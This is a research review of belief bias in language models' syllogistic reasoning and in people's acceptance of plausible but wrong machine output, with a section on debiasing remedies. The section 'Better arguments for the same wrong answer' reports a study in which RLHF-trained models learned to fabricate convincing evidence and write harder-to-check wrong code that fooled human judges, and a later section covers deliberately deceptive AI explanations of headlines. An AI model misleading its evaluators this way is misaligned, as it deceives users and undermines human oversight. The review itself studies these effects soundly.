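Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues reported belief bias in language models in 2022, in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, and published a journal version in 2024. They compared models with people on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, judging syllogisms, and the Wason selection task. In the Wason task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Like people, the models did better when the content of a problem supported the logical answer.

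Models also share at least one human bias unrelated to belief. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that the order of the terms influenced even the largest models in Google's PaLM 2 family, much as it influences people who have to produce a conclusion themselves.

### Ten models and the four types of problem

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging in size from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its 1,280 syllogisms covered all 64 combinations of premises, filled in with nested categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. One valid but unbelievable example is "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats." Each model judged the 30% of syllogisms set aside for testing, once with a one-word answer and once after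 reasoning step by step.

Their measure of bias, the content effect, is the same quantity as the belief effect. The table compares the ten models' average acceptance rates, calculated from the published accuracies, with the pooled 1983 results.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Belief effect | Errors in the direction of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
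| People, 1983 | 89% | 56% | 71% | 10% | 47 | 85% |
| Models, one word | 98% | 64% | 20% | 7% | 23 | 85% |
| Models, step by step | 99% | 92% | 8% | 3% | 5 | 76% |

The models made far fewer errors than the students, but when they answered in one word, their errors favoured belief in the same proportion as the students' errors. Step-by-step reasoning removed more than two thirds of the models' errors, and about three quarters of the rest still favoured belief.

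People and models differ in which arguments belief affects most. Among people tested in 1983, belief had a larger effect on invalid arguments than on valid ones. For the models that answered in one word, the belief effect averaged 34 points on valid arguments and 13 on invalid ones, and no model showed the human pattern. Qwen2.5-7B, the most extreme case, accepted every valid argument with a believable conclusion but only 29% of those with unbelievable conclusions. These models therefore typically erred by rejecting valid arguments because their conclusions were false. They less often accepted invalid arguments because their conclusions were true, which is the mistake readers are likely to miss.

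The two sets of problems differ too much for their overall levels to be compared. The 1983 experiments used a few difficult forms, while the models judged every combination of premises, including easy ones. Some of the valid arguments also depend on an assumption that the models' instructions did not mention. The example about canines is valid only if canines exist, which traditional logic assumes and modern logic does not. A model that applied the modern rule would correctly reject some "valid" arguments. But it should reject them equally often whether or not the conclusion is believable, and the models hardly ever rejected them when it was.

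The belief effect depended less on a model's size than on its generation. When models answered in one word, the effect was 42 points for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and 35 points with 32 billion, but only 19 points for the newer Qwen3 with 4 billion. Among the Gemma models, the middle size had the smallest effect.

### A mean gap of 10.8 points

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) reports a broader test of 14 models on 160 syllogisms. It measures belief bias as accuracy on problems where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on problems where they conflict. This gap averaged 10.8 points and was positive for 12 models, ranging from 47 points for a small Llama model to about 1 point for the strongest models. The other two models had gaps of −8 and −14 points. More accurate models tended to have smaller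 gaps.

That range exaggerates how much the models differ in belief bias. The gap equals the belief effect only when the four types of problem are equally common. Here, half of the syllogisms used nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues counted their conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that the set contained 18 valid believable problems, 58 valid unbelievable, 20 invalid believable and 64 invalid unbelievable. A model that called every argument invalid would get 64 of the 82 agreement problems right but only 20 of the 78 conflict problems. Its gap would be 52 points, even though belief played no part in its answers.

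Each model's overall accuracy and the share of valid arguments it accepted are enough to calculate the gap it would show if belief had no influence.

| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Published gap | Gap expected without belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 2% | 47 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 9% | 32 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | 9% | 12.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
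| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | −14 | −25 |
| Average of all 14 | | | 10.8 | 7 |

The small Llama model rejected nearly everything, which accounts for almost all of its 47 points. Gemma 3 27B seemed biased against believable conclusions, but it accepted too many arguments of every kind, and after adjustment for this it leaned towards believable conclusions by about 11 points. Across the 14 models, roughly 4 of the 10.8 points remain attributable to belief. This probably understates the influence of belief, because about two thirds of the "unbelievable" conclusions were nonsense, and therefore neutral.

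Poddar and colleagues' measure doesn't avoid the problems of the older indices, because a general tendency to say yes or no can still be mistaken for belief bias. They argued that it does avoid them, because the models gave plain right-or-wrong answers.

Accepting an invalid argument is the mistake most likely to mislead a reader, and the four most accurate models almost never made it, at least on short syllogisms. Nearly all of their few errors were rejections of valid arguments.

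### Validity and plausibility inside the model

To look for the source of the bias inside language models, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, just before it answered. They computed a "validity direction" by subtracting the average activity for arguments the model called invalid from the average for those it called valid. They computed a "plausibility direction" in the same way from single statements that the model called true or false.

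In two models examined closely, the validity and plausibility directions had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Comparison directions, such as one separating harmful requests from harmless ones, had similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the plausibility direction reversed most judgements of validity, and the validity direction could likewise reverse judgements of truth. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, those in which the two directions were more similar also showed more belief bias (p = .017).

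Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training text. Most valid arguments that people write down have true premises, so a model is rarely trained on a valid argument with a false premise. This would explain why the models do so badly on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, which always contain at least one false premise. The ideal reader described earlier is in the same situation, and uses belief because it usually predicts validity. The explanation is still a conjecture, because the study did not vary the training text.

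According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), Kim and colleagues traced the parts of a model that handle syllogisms and found a mechanism that works regardless of content but is entangled with the model's knowledge of the world.

Reducing a model's belief bias does not necessarily make it much more accurate. Bertolazzi and colleagues adjusted the activity of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to push it away from judging plausibility. At the layer where this worked best, the belief effect fell from 35 points to 7, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many errors as before, but its errors were much less biased towards believable conclusions. This could still help someone checking the model's work, because an error is easier to notice when it leads to an absurd conclusion.

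### Whether longer reasoning removes the bias

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average belief effect in these ten models from 23 points to 5. The rise in accuracy would have produced some of this reduction by itself. Applied to the average acceptance rates, the signal detection formulas give a gap between the thresholds for believable and unbelievable conclusions of about 1.1 without reasoning and 0.6 with it. If the gap had stayed at 1.1, the belief effect would have been about 11 points. So reasoning seems to have weakened the influence of belief as well as improving logical accuracy, although averaging ten models makes these values rough. The largest Qwen3 model was an exception, with a belief effect of about 6 points both with and without reasoning.

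The validity and plausibility directions were about as similar after step-by-step reasoning as before it. The models apparently worked around the overlap without removing it, so the bias could return when they don't reason step by step.

*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese test of 5,000 valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano got 98.8% right when set to medium reasoning effort and 69.2% at the minimum setting. But Qwen3-32B scored over 99% whether or not it reasoned at length, so high accuracy does not always require long reasoning.

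The correct answer to every BIS problem is "yes", so a low score could mean belief bias or a general tendency to answer "no". Claude 3 Opus, an early-2024 model, scored 7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, but it scored 61% on another set of Japanese problems in which logic and belief conflict. The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues retested GPT-4o on 100 problems it had got wrong. It answered 5 correctly with the original question, 65 with a more polite version, and 87 when asked to reason step by step. The improvement from politeness alone suggests that many of the errors did not come from an inability to follow the logic.

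Poddar and colleagues found no benefit from telling models to think step by step. But the same instructions told the models to respond with exactly one word, so models that don't reason privately may have had nowhere to write out the steps.

Reasoning can also preserve a prior belief. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied three small models on multiple-choice questions and measured prior belief by the probabilities the models gave to each option before reasoning. When a model strongly favoured one option, step-by-step reasoning usually left its answer unchanged, even if that answer was wrong. In the case they analysed most closely, the reasoning on such questions was shorter and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the alternatives, which resembles selective processing in people.

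The benefit also depended on the subject. Reasoning raised one model's accuracy on algebra problems from 24% to 53%, while another model's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 71% to 69%.

Kraishan (2026) ran the most direct test of longer reasoning, but on six biases other than belief bias. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, he gave seven models 30 management decisions, each in two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as an arbitrary number. One of the six biases was anchoring, in which such a number pulls an estimate towards it. Models that reasoned were no less biased than comparable models that did not, and bias did not reliably fall as they reasoned for longer.

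The amount of reasoning varied less than Kraishan intended. He allowed up to 8,192 tokens (pieces of words), but GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 on any problem. Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, and the framing effect was reliably reversed, so human biases may not predict models' errors well.

These results are compatible with the syllogism results. A model can check a syllogism by following a procedure, and more reasoning gives it room to do so. Management decisions have no such procedure, and extra reasoning may only elaborate on the first answer. Many of the arguments people ask models for fall between these two cases.

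### Harder problems and longer arguments

It is still unclear whether the gap widens for models as problems get harder. Neither Bertolazzi and colleagues nor Poddar and colleagues separated easy argument forms from hard ones. Weaker models tend to have larger gaps, but a model that makes almost no errors cannot have a large gap. Both the belief effect and the estimated threshold gap were larger when models had to answer without reasoning, which is closer to putting a person under time pressure. Neither comparison replaces an experiment that gives the same model easy and hard arguments with equally believable conclusions.

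Short syllogisms may no longer be hard enough for that experiment. In 2026, SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, included one on judging validity regardless of content, with versions in 12 languages. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the basic English problems by reducing each syllogism to its form, partly with a language model, and looking up the form in a table of valid ones. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a similar method that rewrites arguments in a standard form, and *UFAL-CUNI* describes one that translates them into logical notation for a separate theorem-proving program. In *Thinking in Schemas*, Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) had the model do the reasoning itself, guided by schemas, and also reduced the content effect substantially.

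A lookup table can check a syllogism, where all the premises are on the page and the form is fixed, but not a ten-page argument. In a longer argument, a model has to decide which statements matter and notice what is missing, and it could fill a gap with a believable assumption without marking it as one. SemEval tested a small part of this by adding irrelevant premises to some problems.

Small error rates also add up. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 50 steps of an argument right only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Real errors are not independent, and a model may catch some of its own. But if the errors it misses tend to have believable results, as with the ten models, those left in a finished argument will be harder to notice than a reader would expect from the error rate.

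Nearly all of these tests also require a model to judge an argument supplied by someone else. Users usually ask for an answer, and the model writes the argument for it. The results of Wan and colleagues suggest that an answer the model favours from the start can shape the argument it then writes, but they come only from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The strongest models in the syllogism studies date from 2025, and their near-perfect scores do not show whether this also happens when a more capable model writes a long argument.

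## How people judge plausible but wrong machine output

Language models usually give reasons with their answers. If a wrong answer sounds true, readers may accept the reasons without checking them, as participants in belief-bias experiments accept invalid arguments whose conclusions they believe. Readers may do this more often when the reasoning is long or they have little time.

The syllogism experiments support some parts of this inference better than others. A few researchers have tested parts of it on real machine output, but most measured something slightly different from belief bias.

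### What carries over from the laboratory

Users of a language model often face the conditions that produce belief bias in the laboratory. They usually have some idea of whether an answer is plausible before they follow the argument for it. The argument can be much harder to check than a syllogism, because it may run for pages and depend on facts the user doesn't know. Most users also stop long before checking everything.

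However, nobody tells users to assume that the premises are true. That would be bad advice, because model output sometimes contains made-up facts. A user who rejects an argument because its conclusion conflicts with what she knows may therefore be reasoning well, although the same answer would count as an error in a belief-bias experiment.

The believable conclusions in the 1983 experiments were also true. A student who accepted the invalid cigarette argument misjudged its logic, but he was right that some addictive things are not cigarettes. When machine output is plausible but wrong, its conclusion is false, so accepting it does more harm. People probably treat the two cases alike if they can't tell them apart, but a false conclusion is more likely to clash with something else they know or can look up.

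The plausibility of a model's answer is presumably some guide to whether it is right, unlike believability in the experiments. It is an excellent guide if most of the model's mistakes are absurd, but a poorer one if they tend to have believable conclusions, as they did in the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested.

Readers judging a syllogism have little to consider except its logic and its content. A model's answer can also be fluent, sound confident and come from a source the reader trusts. Any of these could make readers more likely to accept a wrong answer, even when their prior beliefs have no influence.

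### An illustration with 100 wrong answers

In the pooled 1983 results, students accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. If readers accepted a model's wrong answers at the same rates, they would accept most of the plausible ones and few of the implausible ones.

| | Plausible errors | Implausible errors | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
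| Half of 100 errors plausible | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| 80 of 100 errors plausible | 80 | 20 | 59 |
| Most implausible errors removed | 50 | 10 | 37 |

Readers accept about 41 of the 100 wrong answers if 50 are plausible (0.71 × 50 + 0.10 × 50), and about 59 if 80 are. In the bottom row, a developer has removed 40 of the 50 implausible errors from the first model. The model then makes 40% fewer errors, but the number that readers accept drops only from about 41 to 37, because they would have caught most of the removed errors anyway.

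Belief bias can also lead people to reject a model's correct answers. If readers accepted these answers at the 1983 rates for valid arguments, they would accept 89% of those that sound plausible but only 56% of those that sound wrong. They would reject nearly half of the correct answers that could have changed their minds.

These numbers are only an illustration. The 1983 students saw a few difficult argument forms and judged whether conclusions followed, not whether they were true. The rates also vary widely between experiments. When Stephens and colleagues showed the same people both kinds of conclusion, the acceptance rates were 56% for plausible ones and 37% for implausible ones. At those rates, readers would accept 46.5 of 100 wrong answers if half were plausible and about 52 if 80 were, a difference of about 6 instead of 18.

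### Belief bias and over-reliance on machines

People can also accept a wrong answer simply because a machine produced it. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) distinguish two forms, overlooking problems that the machine missed and following its wrong recommendations.

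Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's answer whether or not it fits their beliefs, whereas belief bias leads them to accept an answer because it fits, regardless of its source. In signal detection terms, automation bias lowers the threshold for accepting any machine answer, while belief bias makes the threshold lower for plausible answers than for implausible ones.

The next table uses invented values for a reader whose sensitivity (d') is 1. With neither bias, both of her thresholds are at the midpoint between right and wrong answers. Belief bias moves them half a unit in opposite directions, and over-reliance lowers both by half a unit.

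| | Right, plausible | Right, implausible | Wrong, plausible | Wrong, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 69% | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| Belief bias | 84% | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| Over-reliance | 84% | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 93% | 69% | 69% | 31% |

If belief bias and over-reliance would each lead a person to accept 50% of plausible wrong answers, an experiment that tests only plausible errors can't distinguish between them. It also needs answers that sound implausible.

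A reader can also accept many wrong answers without over-relying on the model. If a model is right 90% of the time, the log prior odds that an answer is right, L, are ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. For this reader, whose d' is 1, the earlier formula for the ideal threshold, d'/2 − L/d', gives 0.5 − 2.2 = −1.7. With that threshold, she accepts about 96% of the wrong answers. If she rejected more, she would lose more right answers than she caught errors, because her own judgement is weak. A reader with a d' of 2 would accept only about 54% of the wrong answers at the ideal threshold.

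This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the ideal threshold for the first reader returns to the midpoint, and she should accept only 31% of wrong answers. A level of trust that is sensible for a pub quiz can therefore be reckless for a diagnosis, where accepting a wrong answer can do much more harm.

Some evidence suggests that plausibility matters in addition to trust in machines. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which people agreed more with an AI system that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate one whose errors were not human-like. General trust in accurate machines can't easily explain this difference, because the two systems were equally accurate.

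### Predicting what a model will answer

In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) brought belief bias into research on explaining machine decisions. One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict what a model will answer. González and colleagues pointed out that if the model is usually right, people can predict its answers without understanding it, by working out the right answers themselves.

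The models were versions of BERT, a small language model by today's standards, which answered questions by picking words from a short Wikipedia passage. One version was fairly accurate. Another simply took the last word of the question and chose the first place where that word appeared in the passage. The explanation participants saw was a list of the ten words that had most influenced the model's choice.

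González and colleagues compared two ways of finding those words. Plain gradients measure how sensitive the model's output is to each word. Integrated gradients add up this sensitivity as the input changes gradually from a neutral starting point to the real text. The researchers recruited 123 people online to predict the model's answers and showed them the actual answer after each prediction. The table shows the results for the model that followed the silly rule.

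| Highlighted words | Predicted the model's answer | Gave the true answer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 48% |
| Integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |
| Plain gradients | 69% | 6% |

Without highlights, people kept giving the true answer even after repeatedly seeing that the model did not. Their knowledge interfered with a task that called for something other than the true answer, much as it does in a belief-bias experiment.

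Which method looks better also depends on the model tested. People predicted 84% of the accurate model's answers with integrated gradients and 79% with plain gradients. A researcher who tested only that model would have picked integrated gradients, which did worse than plain gradients on the other model.

In a second experiment, 48 people compared highlights from two models and chose the model they thought would perform better. They chose the accurate model over the rule-following one 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients. When the accurate model was paired with a mediocre one, they still chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients, but only 52% with integrated gradients. González and colleagues suggest that people could no longer rely on belief, because both models roughly matched their expectations. But that should have lowered accuracy with both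 methods, and accuracy hardly fell with plain gradients. The highlights themselves probably mattered too, since half of the comments about integrated gradients were complaints about irrelevant words.

Even without highlights, people found the true answer in short passages only about half the time, so some of them may not have been trying hard. Highlighted words are also not an argument, so while the experiments show that beliefs about the right answer distort people's idea of what a model does, they don't show that people accept a model's bad reasoning.

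### Better arguments for the same wrong answer

Developers train many chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of wrong answers that sound right, this training could make a chatbot more convincing without making it more accurate.

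Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. The judges, 35 freelancers with experience in reading and answering questions, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to test it. The table shows how often people accepted wrong output before and after the model was trained with RLHF.

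| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy. On the questions, judges accepted more than half of the trained models' wrong answers. They used the full three minutes per question whether or not the model had been trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

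Wen and colleagues read the arguments to find out what had changed. Both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing and in one case included precise-looking statistics. The trained model also argued consistently for one option, whereas the original sometimes began by defending one and ended by defending the other. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass all the simple tests that the judges wrote.

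These results are often relevant to plausible but wrong output, but they are not evidence of belief bias. Each question had two options, the right one and the wrong one that earlier readers had voted for most. Wen and colleagues compared acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong, so both versions must have defended the same option. Its initial plausibility was the same before and after training, so the rise in acceptance of about 24 points must have come from the arguments.

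It is doubtful whether ordinary training would produce the same effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found what they consider major bugs. During training, the program cut off each passage after 482 tokens, so in most cases the model could not have known the answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Under those conditions, the training could reward almost nothing except bluffing well.

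Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three set-ups with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they withheld the added text again, accuracy fell sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and declining accuracy did not return. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore have mattered as well.

Wen and colleagues replied that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that real judges don't have time to check long passages either. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with human judges. Their critique does not undermine the finding that people believed those particular arguments, but it makes the acceptance rates a poor guide to chatbots in general.

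### Whether readers notice bad logic

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labeled the headline true or false, and people could change their rating. One group saw only this verdict, and the other also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About half of the feedback was deceptive, meaning the system labeled a true headline false or a false one true.

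A deceptive verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The verdict alone accounts for about 70% of the total effect in both cases. Since it contains no argument to misjudge, most of the change looks like reliance on the machine.

Some explanations made claims that would establish the verdict if they were true, and others did not. For example, GPT-3 defended a headline that said the news channel Newsmax was planning to expand. Its explanation was that the channel supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true even if Newsmax had no plan to expand.

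In their 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry and colleagues found that logically invalid explanations were less persuasive. When a deceptive explanation was invalid, people believed false headlines less (a coefficient of −0.35, p = .02). One sentence in the preprint calls this an increase, but the negative sign and the preprint's conclusion both indicate a decrease.

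This suggests that readers notice bad logic even when nobody asks them to look for it, but the result for true headlines doesn't fit that interpretation. A deceptive explanation of a true headline argues that the headline is false, so readers who notice bad logic in it should believe the headline more. The coefficient was −0.31, which is in the opposite direction, although it was not significant (p = .13). Each of the 28 headlines had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines, and the headlines with invalid explanations may just have been less believable.

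People's scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test made no significant difference to how much deceptive feedback affected them, although a three-question test measures reflection only roughly. People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation (0.18, p = .02), possibly because they overestimated their ability to check it.

Such experiments also depend on researchers getting the facts right. The preprint treats the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true in one of its trivia examples, and labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. This mistake does not affect the main results, which concern the headlines.

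An argument can also change how believable its conclusion is. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to 200 common-sense questions were, with and without rationales written by language models. The rationales shifted the ratings, even though people should be able to judge such answers for themselves. A three-sentence syllogism is unlikely to change anyone's mind about cigarettes, but a longer machine-written argument might make its conclusion seem plausible, and the reader might then check the argument less carefully.

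Emotional wording seems to matter less. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), people were 5.5% less accurate, in relative terms, at noticing fallacies when language models had given the arguments an emotional framing, and they found those arguments only slightly more convincing. Whether people detected a fallacy affected their ratings more than the framing did, and they rated arguments as more convincing when they detected none.

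### Confidence, length and source

Steyvers and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of a model's explanations and how much uncertainty they expressed, with three levels of each. Both affected how confident people were that the model's answer was right. The uncertainty wording had a strong effect for every model and question type.

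Readers can reasonably consider how uncertain a model sounds if it sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. Length is a worse cue because a model can pad any answer. Both cues can influence readers who have no prior opinion about the conclusion, so their effects are not belief bias. But if the plausible answers in an experiment also sound more certain than the implausible ones, an experimenter could easily mistake the effect of that certainty for belief bias.

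People don't always trust machines more than other people. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), 505 people judged online comments that contained logical fallacies. Labels attributed the comments to a person, an AI system, a person with AI help, or an AI system with human help, and some people saw no label. People fell for more fallacies when the label named a person as the writer, with or without AI help, and they trusted those comments more. Readers may be more suspicious of someone else's comment when it unexpectedly carries a "written by AI" label than of an answer they asked a chatbot for.

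Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, make the strongest claim about reliance on AI. They propose that AI has become a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation, and that it can lead to "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt a machine's output with minimal scrutiny. They tested this in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports nearly 10,000 individual trials.

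The test is a natural choice for studying surrender, but it makes belief hard to separate from reliance. If a chatbot says that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents, a user may agree because the chatbot said so or because 10 cents was her own first thought. If she also agrees when the chatbot says 7 cents, which few people would think of themselves, reliance is the better explanation.

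### Pathologists under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues ran one of the few studies that tested experts on the kind of work they do and also varied how much time they had. They asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Two weeks later, the same people repeated the estimates with an AI system's prediction on the screen. The system was real, and it was very accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on others.

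For half of the images in each round, participants worked against a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. They could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended.

Rosbach and colleagues were interested in "false confirmation", where a machine's error agrees with a person's. Such cases may be common. In one study they cite, doctors assessed the risk of ear infections returning, and almost none revised a wrong diagnosis when an AI system confirmed it. These cases made up two thirds of all the errors in that study.

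Among the pathologists' wrong estimates, the final answer was 0.61 points further from the system's prediction for every point by which that prediction differed from their own first estimate. That alone does not show bias, as Rosbach and colleagues recognise. Someone who always gave the prediction a weight of 39% and her own estimate 61% would produce the same number.

They therefore compared how much weight people gave to each estimate when the two were close together and when they were far apart.

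| | Weight of own first estimate | Weight of the system's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points of each other | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| More than 15 points apart | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The pathologists seemed to follow the system more when it agreed with their own first estimates. But when the two estimates are nearly the same, it is hard to tell statistically which one a person followed. The first estimates were also two weeks old, and a pathologist who looks at an image again may form a new opinion that happens to be closer to the system's.

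Rosbach and colleagues found that people under time pressure relied on the system more but were less influenced by whether its output matched their own judgment. They had expected time pressure to make the bias worse. The result goes against the simple prediction that making a task harder increases the influence of belief.

A likely reason is that a hurried pathologist can fall back on the machine's answer, whereas someone who can't work out a syllogism in ten seconds has only her beliefs. The pathologist also has to make an effort to form her own opinion. People know that whisky is addictive without having to think about it, but she has to look at an image to estimate its percentage of tumour cells, and the countdown interrupts her.

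The weaker relationship could also be a statistical effect. Hurried first estimates are probably less precise, and random errors in them would make agreement a poorer predictor of the final answer even if the bias had not changed. The study also had only 28 participants, which is too few to conclude that time pressure protects people from false confirmation. Rosbach and colleagues cite mixed results from other professions. Criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs under time pressure, but it did not significantly increase confirmation bias in software testing.

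### The experiment that is missing

A search of one preprint server found no experiment that varies the believability, correctness and difficulty of machine-written arguments together, though one may have been published elsewhere. The closest match was *Confirmation bias*, a paper on AI supervision that uses modified belief-bias syllogisms. In its first study, people who worked with a language model without seeing arguments for both possible answers were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. So they must sometimes have rejected the model's right answers, which is under-reliance.

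The missing experiment would need right and wrong answers, half of them plausible and half not, each with an argument that is either easy or hard to check. A separate group would have to rate the answers for plausibility before seeing any arguments, because the arguments can change the ratings. The arguments would need to match in length and expressed confidence. Labelling the same text as written by a person or by a machine would help separate belief bias from over-reliance.

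A larger belief effect on the hard arguments would not by itself show that difficulty makes people rely more on belief, since a constant gap between the thresholds can produce the same result. The experiment would therefore need enough answers of each kind to estimate thresholds and sensitivity separately. Each argument might take several minutes to judge, compared with about ten seconds for a syllogism.

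## What helps readers resist a plausible conclusion

A remedy for belief bias can narrow the gap between the standards readers apply to believable and unbelievable conclusions, make readers better at telling good arguments from bad ones, or give them something easier to check. The difference matters because a remedy that only makes readers more suspicious will lead them to reject more good arguments as well as more bad ones.

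### Stronger instructions

The easiest remedy is to explain the task better. One of the experiments that Newstead and colleagues published in 1992 suggested that people could overcome belief bias if the instructions stressed logical necessity. Evans, Newstead, Allen and Pollard followed this up with three experiments in *Debiasing by instruction* (1994).

In the first, they stressed necessity and the bias remained. The second copied the 1992 instructions and problems exactly, and believability still had a significant effect. In the third, they gave people more elaborate instructions that did not specifically mention necessity, and these did significantly reduce the effect of belief. Taking all the evidence together, they concluded that elaborate instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it. (Ghasemi and colleagues describe the successful instructions as putting more emphasis on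 necessity, which contradicts the 1994 abstract.)

These results fit poorly with the misinterpreted necessity account. If people accept invalid conclusions because they misunderstand "necessary", instructions about necessity should have helped most. However, stressing the word may not help people much if they misunderstand it.

A smaller belief effect also doesn't prove that people are relying less on belief. In an invented example, a reader has a d' of 1 and thresholds at c = −0.5 and 0.5, and strict instructions raise both thresholds by one unit.

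| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Belief effect | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 84% | 50% | 50% | 16% | 34 | 67% |
| After | 50% | 16% | 16% | 2% | 24 | 62% |

The belief effect falls by 10 points even though the gap between the reader's thresholds stays the same, and she gets fewer answers right. But she also accepts far fewer invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which could make the change worthwhile if those are the dangerous mistakes.

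The way people give their answer may matter too. *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* describes two studies of people trained in the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones. When the participants then assessed everyday arguments, belief bias disappeared if they had to justify their assessments in writing but remained if they used a rating scale. Justifying an answer is probably not enough without the training, because the students in the first 1983 experiment explained all their answers aloud and were still strongly biased.

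Discussing a problem with others helps somewhat. In the first study in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, by Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 239 Argentinian undergraduates judged syllogisms either alone or in groups. The groups did better overall, but not significantly better on invalid syllogisms, which include the arguments most likely to mislead.

### Short training

Short training has worked well on other reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested 147 French speakers on three kinds of problem, including versions of the bat-and-ball problem. The training group answered three problems of each kind and, after each one, read a short explanation of the right answer and the tempting wrong one, without any algebra. A control group solved the same problems without explanations.

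Before and after the training, participants gave a first answer under time pressure while remembering something else, and then a considered one. Immediately after the training, most people solved the problems correctly, even in their first answers. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues had already found this for the bat-and-ball problem in *From bias to sound intuiting* (2021), and for the other two kinds of problem in *Debiasing System 1* (2022). The training seems to change what people notice straight away, so it should still help when they are in a hurry. However, *Boosting debiasing*, which tested repeated training on 120 adults, notes that a sizeable group remains biased after a single session.

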